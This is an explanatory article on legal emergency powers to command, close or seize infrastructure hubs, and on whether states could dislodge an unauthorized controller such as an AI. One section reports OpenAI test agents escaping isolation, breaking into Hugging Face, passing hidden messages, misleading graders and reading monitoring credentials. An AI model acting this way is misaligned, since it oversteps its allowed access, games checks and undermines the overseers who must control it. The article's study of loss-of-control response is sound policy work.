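# State emergency powers to seize, shut down or take over infrastructure operators

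## Hubs, controllers and emergency powers

Emergency powers over infrastructure let a government override the management of companies that run communications, energy, payments and transport. Depending on the law, officials may give such a company orders, close its facilities, cut off what it needs to operate, run it temporarily, or permanently take it from its owners. Legislatures wrote many of these laws with war in mind, but some newer ones also cover cyberattacks and breakdowns in essential supplies.

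Usually, a facility's lawful managers control it and the government wants them to do something different. The case is harder when the managers have lost control, for example because an intruder has the passwords, a dismissed director refuses to leave, or the control software acts on instructions from an AI system that nobody put in charge. Whether the government could shut such a facility down, and how fast, depends on what the law permits and who is able to stop the machines, though people often assume it would simply do so.

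### Hubs and those who run them

A hub is a facility or system that much of a network's traffic, power, money or goods must pass through. One example is an internet exchange, whose operator runs switching equipment that lets separate networks swap traffic directly. The networks therefore rely less on other companies to carry their traffic, as TelcoNews explains. Traffic at the Frankfurt exchange, Europe's largest, reached a record 19.6 terabits per second on July 7, 2026, according to its operator, DE-CIX (2026).

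For electricity, the nearest equivalent is a grid control room. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) describes one that manages the flow of power for more than 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, D.C. Its staff tell power producers when to raise or lower their output. CHIPS, a private American payment network for large transfers between banks, had 42 participants in 2025 and moved about $2 trillion among them every business day, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics*. Ports can also be hubs. Rotterdam handled 428.4 million tons of cargo in 2025 (Port of Rotterdam, 2026).

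Some hubs and controllers are harder to bypass than others. When Rotterdam's quays were congested in 2025, shippers sent a good deal of container traffic to other ports. Nobody can reroute a region's electricity through another region's control room in the same way, although PJM runs a second control room of its own in parallel.

The operator is the company or body that lawfully runs a hub. It does not have to own the equipment. PJM, for example, directs power lines and generators on behalf of many owners but owns none itself. The operator has legal control, which is the recognized right to give orders to the hub's staff and systems. Operational control is the practical ability to make the machines act, through credentials, software, staff and physical access. Normally the same people have both. An unauthorized controller is anyone or anything that directs a hub without a legal right to do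 so. It may be an intruder, a defiant manager or an AI.

An automated operator is software that runs a hub's functions without a person approving each action. PJM's control room does not quite fit this definition. Its computers test "what if" scenarios against readings from hundreds of thousands of points on the grid every four seconds, but people make the real-time decisions, according to PJM's *Keeping the Lights On*. The Frankfurt exchange comes closer in how it handles routing. Of its roughly 1,000 member networks, 770 use a shared route server, according to the Internet Society's *DE-CIX Frankfurt*. The server automatically passes routing information among them, so they don't need a separate agreement with every other member. An automated operator is acceptable in itself but becomes a problem when it takes instructions from someone who has no right to give them.

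### Why holding a hub gives leverage

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the best-known account of the power that hubs confer. It begins with how networks grow. A newcomer gains most by connecting where many others already have, so well-connected points attract still more connections, and after a while leaving makes sense only if everyone else leaves too. Hubs can form this way without anyone planning them. In 1973, a group of European and American banks set up SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. They wanted something faster than telex, and they did not want to depend on a system that one New York bank was developing. By 2016, SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year.

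A state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or penalize other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Governments have used SWIFT for both. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, and SWIFT found it especially hard to resist because it kept a duplicate data center in Virginia. In March 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, prohibited messaging services for listed Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, which locked Iran's major financial institutions, including its central bank, out of the international payment system.

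Farrell and Newman argue that this leverage depends on jurisdiction and institutions as well as the hub's position in the network. A state outside the hub's jurisdiction has nobody it can compel, and a state with jurisdiction still needs laws and agencies that can issue binding demands. Their contrasting case is the internet. Many of its hubs are in the United States, and American agencies could oblige the companies there to hand over information. But they argue that Washington had no domestic institutions for demanding that those companies cut another country off, and that it had largely committed itself to leaving online commerce alone.

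In the Iranian case, the order went to a company, SWIFT, which carried it out. Its chief executive called the disconnection extraordinary and unprecedented, and said that the EU's decision forced his organization to act. Jurisdiction gives a state lawful managers who will comply and who can make the equipment do what the law requires. An unauthorized controller has no jurisdiction or institutions, but it may not need them, since it already directs the equipment. Farrell and Newman's theory concerns states, so it does not show how much an intruder or an AI could extract from a hub, but its chokepoint part seems to apply to anyone who can block traffic there.

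### The parts of an emergency power

Section 809 of Title 16 of the United States Code allows the federal government to take temporary control of hydroelectric dams. Its trigger, the condition that someone must declare or find before officials may use the power, is the President's opinion that "the safety of the United States demands it." Its addressee, the person or company that the order tells to act, is the holder of the dam's federal license, who must receive the order in writing. PolicyRisk's *Title 16, §809* reproduces both clauses. According to the official text from GPO (2015), the government's printer, the United States may enter the project, take possession of it, manage it for as long as the President thinks necessary, and then give it back. A federal commission sets fair compensation, based on a reasonable peacetime profit plus the cost of restoring the property, less the value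 of any useful improvements the government has made.

The remaining part is court review, where an owner asks a judge to examine the order or the payment, and laws on it differ widely. Under Section 706, the American wartime law on communications, an owner who thinks the offered sum is too low receives 75 percent of it and may sue for the rest, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 47*. Australia has exempted its powers over critical infrastructure from its general statute on judicial review, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. Court review affects the speed of a takeover mainly if a judge can halt it while it is under way, because disputes over payment can be settled later.

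Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* applies to any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, including damage from disruption to a communications system or to a supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel. If the government is satisfied that new regulations are necessary, urgent and proportionate, it can use them to do nearly anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating property "with or without compensation." The limits are mostly procedural. Regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then, but ministers may make new ones. Ministers must also consider the importance of courts being able to hear challenges.

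Under the British act, emergency regulations can set a prison term of at most three months for disobedience. That may be enough to make a telecoms executive comply, but it would do little to deter an unauthorized controller, such as someone who has just seized a payment system, and it would not deter software at all.

### Five acts that people run together

"Taking over" a company can mean several different things in law, and they call for cooperation from different people.

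| Act | What the state does | Whose cooperation it needs | Who owns the business afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Orders the operator to do something or to stop | The operator's | The same owners |
| Close | Puts a facility out of service or has its equipment removed | The operator's, or that of officials on site | The same owners |
| Cut off supply | Stops the electricity, connections or other inputs that the facility needs | The suppliers' | The same owners |
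| Take possession | Directs the business in the owners' place | The managers' and staff's | The same owners |
| Take ownership | Transfers the business to the state | The managers' and staff's, under a new owner | The state |

The Defense Production Act lets an American president order companies to put government orders first. Section 706 of the Communications Act, as published on govinfo, includes the power to close a radio station and remove its equipment. The dam provision lets the government take possession of a dam, but the owner later gets it back. Britain's Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939 also separates possession from ownership, listing control of an "undertaking" (a business) separately from the acquisition of property.

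Taking possession or ownership of infrastructure is drastic for its owners, but it may be the mildest option for an unauthorized controller. Both measures change who has the right to give orders, and a controller who never relied on that right loses nothing until somebody also changes the passwords or gets to the switches. Cutting off supply is a much more modest legal step, but it can be done from outside without the cooperation of anyone in the building.

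Australia has a power that does not fit neatly in the table. Under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the government can direct a company to act during a serious cyber incident if the company is "unwilling or unable" to respond properly. *Government Assistance*, a page from the country's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), explains that if such a direction would not be practical or effective, the home affairs minister may authorize a request that a government agency do the work on the company's computers itself. The Prime Minister and the defence minister must first agree. This resembles possession, except that the agency takes control of the company's computers but not its management. The power is a last resort and covers only computer-related acts.

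### The claim that the state can always remove an unauthorized controller

U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 93-549*, from 1973, counted 470 provisions of federal law that proclaimed emergencies had brought into force. Under them a president could, among other things, seize property and take control of all transportation and communication. With a list that long, it is natural to conclude that the state can always remove an unauthorized controller if it has to. That conclusion rests on five premises:

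1. Officials learn in time that the hub is in the wrong hands.
2. A law lets them act against that kind of facility.
3. The order reaches someone able and willing to carry it out.
4. Carrying it out ends the controller's hold.
5. The state can bear losing what the hub does.

The 470 provisions are relevant mainly to premise 2, but the conclusion depends on all five premises, so it can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. For example, if each had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 59 percent (0.9^5). The 90 percent figure is made up, and the premises are surely not independent, since officials who find out late will also have less time to locate somebody who can act.

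The state usually has more than one power to try. If the operator cannot carry out an order, the electricity company might be able to. So the claim requires only one power for which premises 2 to 5 all hold, and officials who find out early enough to use it.

Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 fails if the manager refuses the order or can't be found, while premise 4 fails if the manager complies but someone else still controls the machines. Australia's lawmakers evidently doubted both premises, since they provided for government technicians to step in.

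A hub confers leverage because others find it hard to do without. Farrell and Newman recall that in 2008 a ship's anchor severed two undersea cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. A government that closes a hub to dislodge its controller does that sort of damage on purpose. Premise 5 therefore becomes less safe the more a facility deserves to be called a hub, and a controller able to reason about its position would know this.

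### The example hub

A hypothetical case, the example hub, makes the premises easier to test. A company runs an internet exchange and the surrounding data center, where other businesses rent space for their computers. The hub's switching software routes traffic, and its power software draws power from the public grid, batteries or diesel generators. Both programs have worked for years without a person approving each action, and the company was content with that. Now both have begun to follow instructions from an AI that nobody authorized.

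The AI may have gained control through stolen credentials, or because an engineer gave a software assistant far wider permissions than it needed. Either way, the company is still the legal operator, but it has lost operational control, at least over switching and power. Its directors still hold all their licenses and contracts, its engineers still have keys to the building, and all of them would welcome help.

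The directors would therefore be willing to obey an order. It is much less clear that they could carry it out, because their engineers' commands go through the same software that the AI now controls. The readings on the engineers' screens also go through that software, so the company may not know for some time that it has anything to report.

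## Deciding that a hub is in the wrong hands

Before the government can order anything at the example hub, somebody has to notice that the machines are behaving oddly and work out why. The cause could be an intruder, an ordinary fault or a quarrel over who runs the company. The finding then has to reach an official who has the power to declare an emergency. These steps can take longer than carrying out the order.

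### How long it took in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models were working as agents, which is software that carries out long tasks by itself. They got past that isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

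Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a later technical report by OpenAI. The time when Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze of a second, more detailed account. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) is the source for the White House briefing.

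| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research network. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal software service. Responders find that the service has an intruder with an administrator's powers, and take it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
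| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement. It does not know whose model was responsible. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
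| July 20 | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its own models were probably responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| July 23 | A White House official says that the President's technology adviser has had a briefing. |

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI worked out that its own models were behind it nine days after it began and 23 days after the first alert. Until then, nobody could have said who should receive an emergency order. By that time there was nothing left to stop at Hugging Face, although agents in later tests had started breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

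Hugging Face did not need to know who the intruder was to shut it out, because its engineers still had operational control. They could close the way in, cancel the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines. The company at the example hub can't do these things, so it needs the state's help. A state generally has to say what kind of emergency it faces before it may use its powers.

Both companies had warnings. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the break-in, according to noze, but nobody connected them or treated them as urgent enough. At OpenAI, one team noticed as early as May 26 that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the messages meant. So the delay came mostly from people misjudging what they saw, and more sensors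 alone would not have removed it.

Even after OpenAI took an alert seriously, it was slow to act by the standards of software. The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that raised the alert. OpenAI reported the whole family of models shut down by July 23, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. The shutdown took ten days even though OpenAI had the legal right to stop every copy and plenty of reason to do so.

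The government first heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relays Reuters reporting, says Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. It also says the two companies first communicated on July 20, which does not fit with OpenAI's customer inquiry of July 17. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. On either version, law enforcement knew about a break-in at least four days before anybody could tell it who was responsible. On July 31, ten days after the public announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing.

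It is hard to know whether a real takeover of a hub would go faster or slower. These agents were trying to get test answers and did not try to hold Hugging Face to ransom. OpenAI found that they had tried to mislead the test's automatic graders, but found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. An AI that was trying to keep a hub might hide better. On the other hand, both companies are unusually good at investigating attacks. Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it would normally expect to take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so it had to run a downloadable model on its own machines, which a port or a regional power company might not think of doing.

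Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed similar cases in which their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Telling an intruder from a fault

In November 2026 the United States had the opposite problem, a run of failures that looked like an attack. On Friday, November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the country for more than four hours. The following Monday, trouble at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, delayed online transactions at several banks, and United Airlines delayed departures. On Tuesday, some Apple services failed and a classified network at the National Security Agency slowed down.

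ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) gives an ordinary explanation for each outage. Workers replacing old copper wire with fiber-optic cable in Arkansas had flooded the aviation network with data, which overwhelmed an older system. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, Apple an internal update, and the National Security Agency routine maintenance. United cited only a "technology issue" but ruled out a cyberattack.

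*As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on November 18 that the failures were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. He conceded that their timing raised questions and limited his answer to what officials knew that day. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said more bluntly that there was "zero" information pointing to a malign actor, according to the headline of the Associated Press report *Rubio says there's 'zero' information that U.S. outages are caused by a malign actor* (2026).

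The officials are probably right. Most of the causes are specific, and a cable replacement in Arkansas has no obvious connection with a bug at a bank. But the explanations came largely from the organizations whose systems had failed, which could explain the failures because they knew what they had just changed. If an intruder had struck during maintenance, they would have given much the same explanation. OpenAI's trouble in early July also began as an outage, and staff found only during repairs that something had taken over the service. At the example hub, the engineers would look for the cause on screens that the AI controls.

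Investigators can also be reassured too early. On June 27, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about odd activity and correctly identified its source, but they underestimated what that source could do and let the test continue.

Suppose that an ownership dispute leaves the example hub with two rival boards, each board dismisses the other's managers, and both sets of managers have working passwords. The logs would show who gave each command, but a court would have to decide who had the right to give it. A government that stepped in before the court ruled would in effect be choosing a board. An AI using permissions that an engineer granted it by mistake could cause similar confusion, because every command it gave would look properly authorized.

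### Who may declare an emergency

A well-founded suspicion still has to reach the right official, who differs from law to law. The American dam provision depends on the President's opinion, while Australia's power to work on a company's computers requires three ministers to agree. The example hub carries communications, draws on the public grid and houses other companies' computers, so several agencies might each think another was in charge.

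As of September 2026, the U.S. Congress had passed no law on what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report one, how long an investigation should take or who should conduct it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Several American states also have reporting laws, but LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that these arguably did not cover the Hugging Face break-in and would have required very little information if they had. Policymakers therefore depend on what the companies choose to disclose about the break-in, as IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out.

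*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the nonprofit research institution RAND, had described much of this a year earlier. It covers cases in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. The researchers found no agreement about which abilities make such a loss of control possible or which warning signs matter most. Governments rely on developers to test and monitor their own models, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently under test than in use. The researchers also found that companies' safety frameworks took different approaches to escalation, and that there was no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. OpenAI's on-call staff were in that position on June 27, when they had to decide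 whether an alert was serious enough to escalate.

Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detection, well-defined escalation protocols and regular training exercises at AI companies. They also suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting. Agreeing on the definition may be the hardest of these. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether control can be regained. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves that possibility open, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control.

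If an emergency statute used the second kind of definition as its trigger, officials could declare an emergency only after they stopped seeing a way for their powers to work. Stix and colleagues propose degrees instead, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. The lowest degree, "deviation," covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. The Hugging Face break-in would probably belong there. So might the first day of a takeover at the example hub, while traffic still flowed normally, and that would be the best day to act.

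### Emergencies that do not exist

The danger of a low threshold is that officials may act when nothing is wrong. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of AI catastrophe may make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred.

Presidents have stretched the word "emergency" before. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, recounts how President Trump declared a national emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall that Congress had repeatedly refused to fund. Unlawful crossings were then near a 40-year low, and Trump said he didn't need to do it but wanted the wall built faster. An official who wanted control of an internet exchange could similarly describe an ordinary outage as a takeover, and outsiders would have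 trouble proving otherwise. The November outages are slight evidence against this concern, since they gave the administration a ready pretext and its senior officials instead spent the week calming people down.

Defenders of emergency powers usually answer that good drafting, such as a narrow trigger, can prevent abuse. A law that required a sudden, unforeseen event would have ruled out the border declaration. For hubs, though, a trigger based on damage may come too late, because a controller can hold a facility for weeks before harming anyone. A trigger based on who controls the machines could come earlier, but officials would have to establish who controls them, which took OpenAI 23 days. A law can combine both kinds of trigger. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act does this in its list of events that companies must report, which ranges from ten deaths to the sabotage of a shutdown instruction,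 according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Expiry dates have a poor record in the United States. In 1976, a Senate committee was appalled to find four national emergencies in force, according to the Cato Institute. The number has since reached 54, according to Elena Chachko in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, and Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end one against a president's wishes. The Cato Institute proposes that declarations instead lapse after about 20 days unless Congress approves them. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have allowed 30 days. The bill passed House and Senate committees in December 2024 with only one vote against, but nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*.

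Such limits would stop a government from quietly keeping a company it had seized. They would do much less about a mistaken shutdown of a payment network or a control room, because most of the damage comes in the first hours or days.

Court review after the event does not slow anyone down. Legal scholars defending a test for emergency measures, also in Notice & Comment, say the test should be used only with active courts and clear expiry dates. But Chachko notes that American courts have long deferred to presidents on whether an emergency measure is needed. Review would still be worth having, because an owner could win compensation and officials would know they might have to produce their evidence. However, a court can't recover the time lost while a hub was closed, and review works only if somebody preserves the logs.

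However the law is drafted, acting sooner means acting on more false alarms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an unauthorized controller causes 10 of every 1,000 serious failures at hubs. An early check catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, so officials get about 59 alarms, 9 of them real. If two more days of investigation cut the wrongly flagged share to 0.5 percent, they get about 14 alarms, still with 9 real. But two days is most of the time the Hugging Face break-in lasted.

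Whether to wait depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Acting now is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *B* is the harm that acting now would prevent, and *C* is the harm done by acting on a false alarm. With the early check, *B* has to be more than 5.5 times *C*. After two more days, *B* only has to be a little over half of *C*, if that much harm can still be prevented.

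OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff who receive one of its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it designed that monitoring knowing what to look for. The 30-minute rule makes sense for a company pausing its own tests, because a false alarm delays some of its research. A government that closed an internet exchange under the same rule would cut off businesses and perhaps hospitals every time the alarm was false.

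Officials could still use the rule for smaller steps. Within the first half hour, they could order the company at the example hub to keep its logs and send an engineer to check whether the switches match what the screens show. Either step would do little harm if the alarm were false, and the engineer might find the evidence officials would need before closing anything.

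## Ordering a company to act: the Defense Production Act

The mildest way for officials to take control of what a company does is to leave its managers in place and give them an order. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Presidents have since used it for many other purposes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, both the Trump and Biden administrations invoked it, for example to put vaccine-related contracts ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

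The Act's powers to order companies to act are in Title I. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* requires only that the President deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." He does not have to declare an emergency, and he can give the order to anyone he finds capable of doing the work.

### How a rated order works

The President has delegated these powers over most industrial goods to the Commerce Department, which lets other agencies use the priority power for approved programs. Those agencies place rated orders, which a company must put ahead of its ordinary business. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a rated order to contain a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use. The delivery date must be specific, so "immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not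 count.

There are two ratings, DO and DX. If a company can't meet all its delivery dates, it must fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then unrated ones. If a manufacturer has promised network switches to a bank and then receives a DO order that it can fill on time only with those switches, the bank has to wait. If a DX order for the same switches arrives the next day, the DO customer may have to wait too.

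The company must normally accept a rated order, and it can't charge more than it would for a similar unrated one. If it cannot deliver by the date requested, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. The Commerce Department can override these rules. A company that accepts must use rated orders with its own suppliers, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

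| Kind of order | Time the company has to accept or reject it |
|---|---|
| DO | 15 working days |
| DX | 10 working days |
| Emergency order to prepare for an imminent hazard | As the order specifies, but at least 12 hours |
| Emergency order after a hazard has occurred | As the order specifies, but at least 6 hours |

The Commerce Department introduced the emergency limits in 2014, when it also extended rated orders to protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The limits cover only the company's answer, and delivery may take much longer. Six hours is very fast for government purchasing, but OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored passwords in less time.

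A company that puts the government first may have to break contracts with other customers. Section 707 of the Act protects it from paying damages for anything that results from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Under Section 103, willfully disobeying an order is a crime that carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is negligible for a large company, so the main deterrent is presumably the risk of prison for its executives.

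### Priority and allocation

A priority rating changes the order in which a company serves its customers. Allocation, the other power in Title I, controls what the company may do with its goods, services or facilities. An allocation can be a set-aside, which reserves capacity for future rated orders, or an allotment, which caps how much of something may go to a particular use. It can also be a directive, which requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*.

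The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government used allocation during the Korean War to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. It has seldom done so since. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, who describes the allocation clause as the sort of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching."

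In the summer of 2026, the government used a directive to restrict exports of tungsten scrap and of "black mass," the powder that recyclers get by shredding old batteries. On July 30, the President found that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and essential to national defense. The Commerce Department published its order on August 6, and it stays in effect until August 27, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026). From August 27, 2026, four weeks after the President's finding, sellers had to make all their monthly sales of these materials to American buyers unless they obtained an exception, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains.

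The department could move faster by sending an order directly to one company. But it must first prepare a plan that includes a written finding on national defense, the order's aims and duration, and an evaluation of the order's effect on the civilian market. That evaluation would take a lot of work for a hub, because so many other businesses depend on the hub.

### What the Act has lost and when it expires

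Title II of the original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, which means taking it for public use. When Congress first renewed the Act in 1953, it let that title expire, along with powers over prices and wages, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate loans, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act still allows the government to demand goods and services from an operator. If the operator refuses, officials can prosecute it or ask a court to enforce the order, but they would need another law to seize the company or its plant.

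The Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but most of it will lapse after December 11 unless Congress extends it again. It had lapsed in October 2025, and in November Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A defense bill then extended it to September 30. One line in a stopgap spending bill, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it to December 11. That bill became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

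Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* says that during a lapse agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, though they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. Section 707, which protects against damages claims, is one of the few provisions that never expire. An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered all the fighting in the Gulf War. In January 1991, the President delegated similar priority powers under the Selective Service Act and related laws to the Commerce Department, which still holds them. The government could use these powers in another lapse, but Congress wrote those laws mainly for military supply, and they would be an awkward basis for orders about an internet exchange.

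A pending House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would also limit Title I to public health emergencies and to national emergencies and natural disasters that the President has declared. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The new condition might not restrict presidents much, since they can declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are already in force.

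### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those terms, but in January Hegseth had directed that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use." He now threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted that language by that Friday.

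The dispute over Claude came closer than any earlier one to testing whether the Defense Production Act can force a company to change how its AI may be used, although Claude is not a hub and Anthropic was its lawful operator.

Rozenshtein argued the day after the meeting that the answer depends on whether the government demands an existing service or a changed product. If the Pentagon had only wanted to use Claude ahead of other customers, an ordinary priority order would have been enough. Removing the contractual restrictions was a harder case. The government could say that it wanted the same model on different terms, and that the statute lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of what it sold, that it offered Claude to nobody without them, and that the regulation lets a company refuse to provide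 a service it does not perform. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favored the government.

He was more doubtful that the government could make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions from the model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have taken the view that the government can make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make. Baker objects that Congress would have needed to state this clearly, and it didn't. Courts have also become wary of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous statutes. But the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, and the government could describe retraining that way.

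The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple's help, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in other laws. The government's position would be stronger under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion. Even so, Rozenshtein expected that courts might be reluctant to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech if training a model counts as expression, which courts have not settled.

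The same distinction would matter if the manager of a hub, such as an internet exchange, were defying the government. An order to give emergency traffic priority would require the exchange to provide a service it already offers, while an order to rewrite its switching software would require a changed product. A defiant manager would have a respectable argument for refusing the second order, though a manager who wanted help would have no reason to raise it.

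Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to respond to a formal order by complying under protest and asking a court to suspend it, which courts can sometimes do within days. The Pentagon dropped the threat without issuing an order and instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure meant to keep a supplier's products out of military systems. Rozenshtein pointed out that the two approaches are hard to reconcile, because an order under the Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national defense. The designation was probably attractive because it did not depend on Anthropic's cooperation, whereas retraining a model requires the people who know how to do it.

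Courts have since disagreed about the designation. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* in The Next Web (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

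These rulings don't settle what the Defense Production Act allows, because the designations rest on other laws. But the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That concern is about operational control, and it applied even though nobody doubted Anthropic's right to run the models.

### Whether the Act covers an order to stop

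The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to supply more than it was willing to. If the wrong people controlled a hub, the government might instead want the company to stop supplying anything.

There is a fair case that Title I allows this. The statute lets the President allocate services and facilities "to such extent as he shall deem necessary," and that extent could be zero. The Code of Federal Regulations lists stopping production of an item and prohibiting the use of selected facilities as examples of what a directive can require. The 2026 minerals order was also largely a prohibition. It required a finding that the minerals were scarce, but under the regulation that condition applies to controlling the general distribution of a material, and an internet exchange sells a service.

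The case against using the Act to order a shutdown starts with the word "allocate," which normally means dividing up something that people want. Stopping one use of copper leaves more for another, but closing an internet exchange produces nothing the military needs. The regulation fits this narrower meaning because it reserves allocation orders for cases where supply is too short for defense needs or where priority ratings alone would cause severe and prolonged disruption. It also bars orders that make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market, and a company forced to close would give up its entire share.

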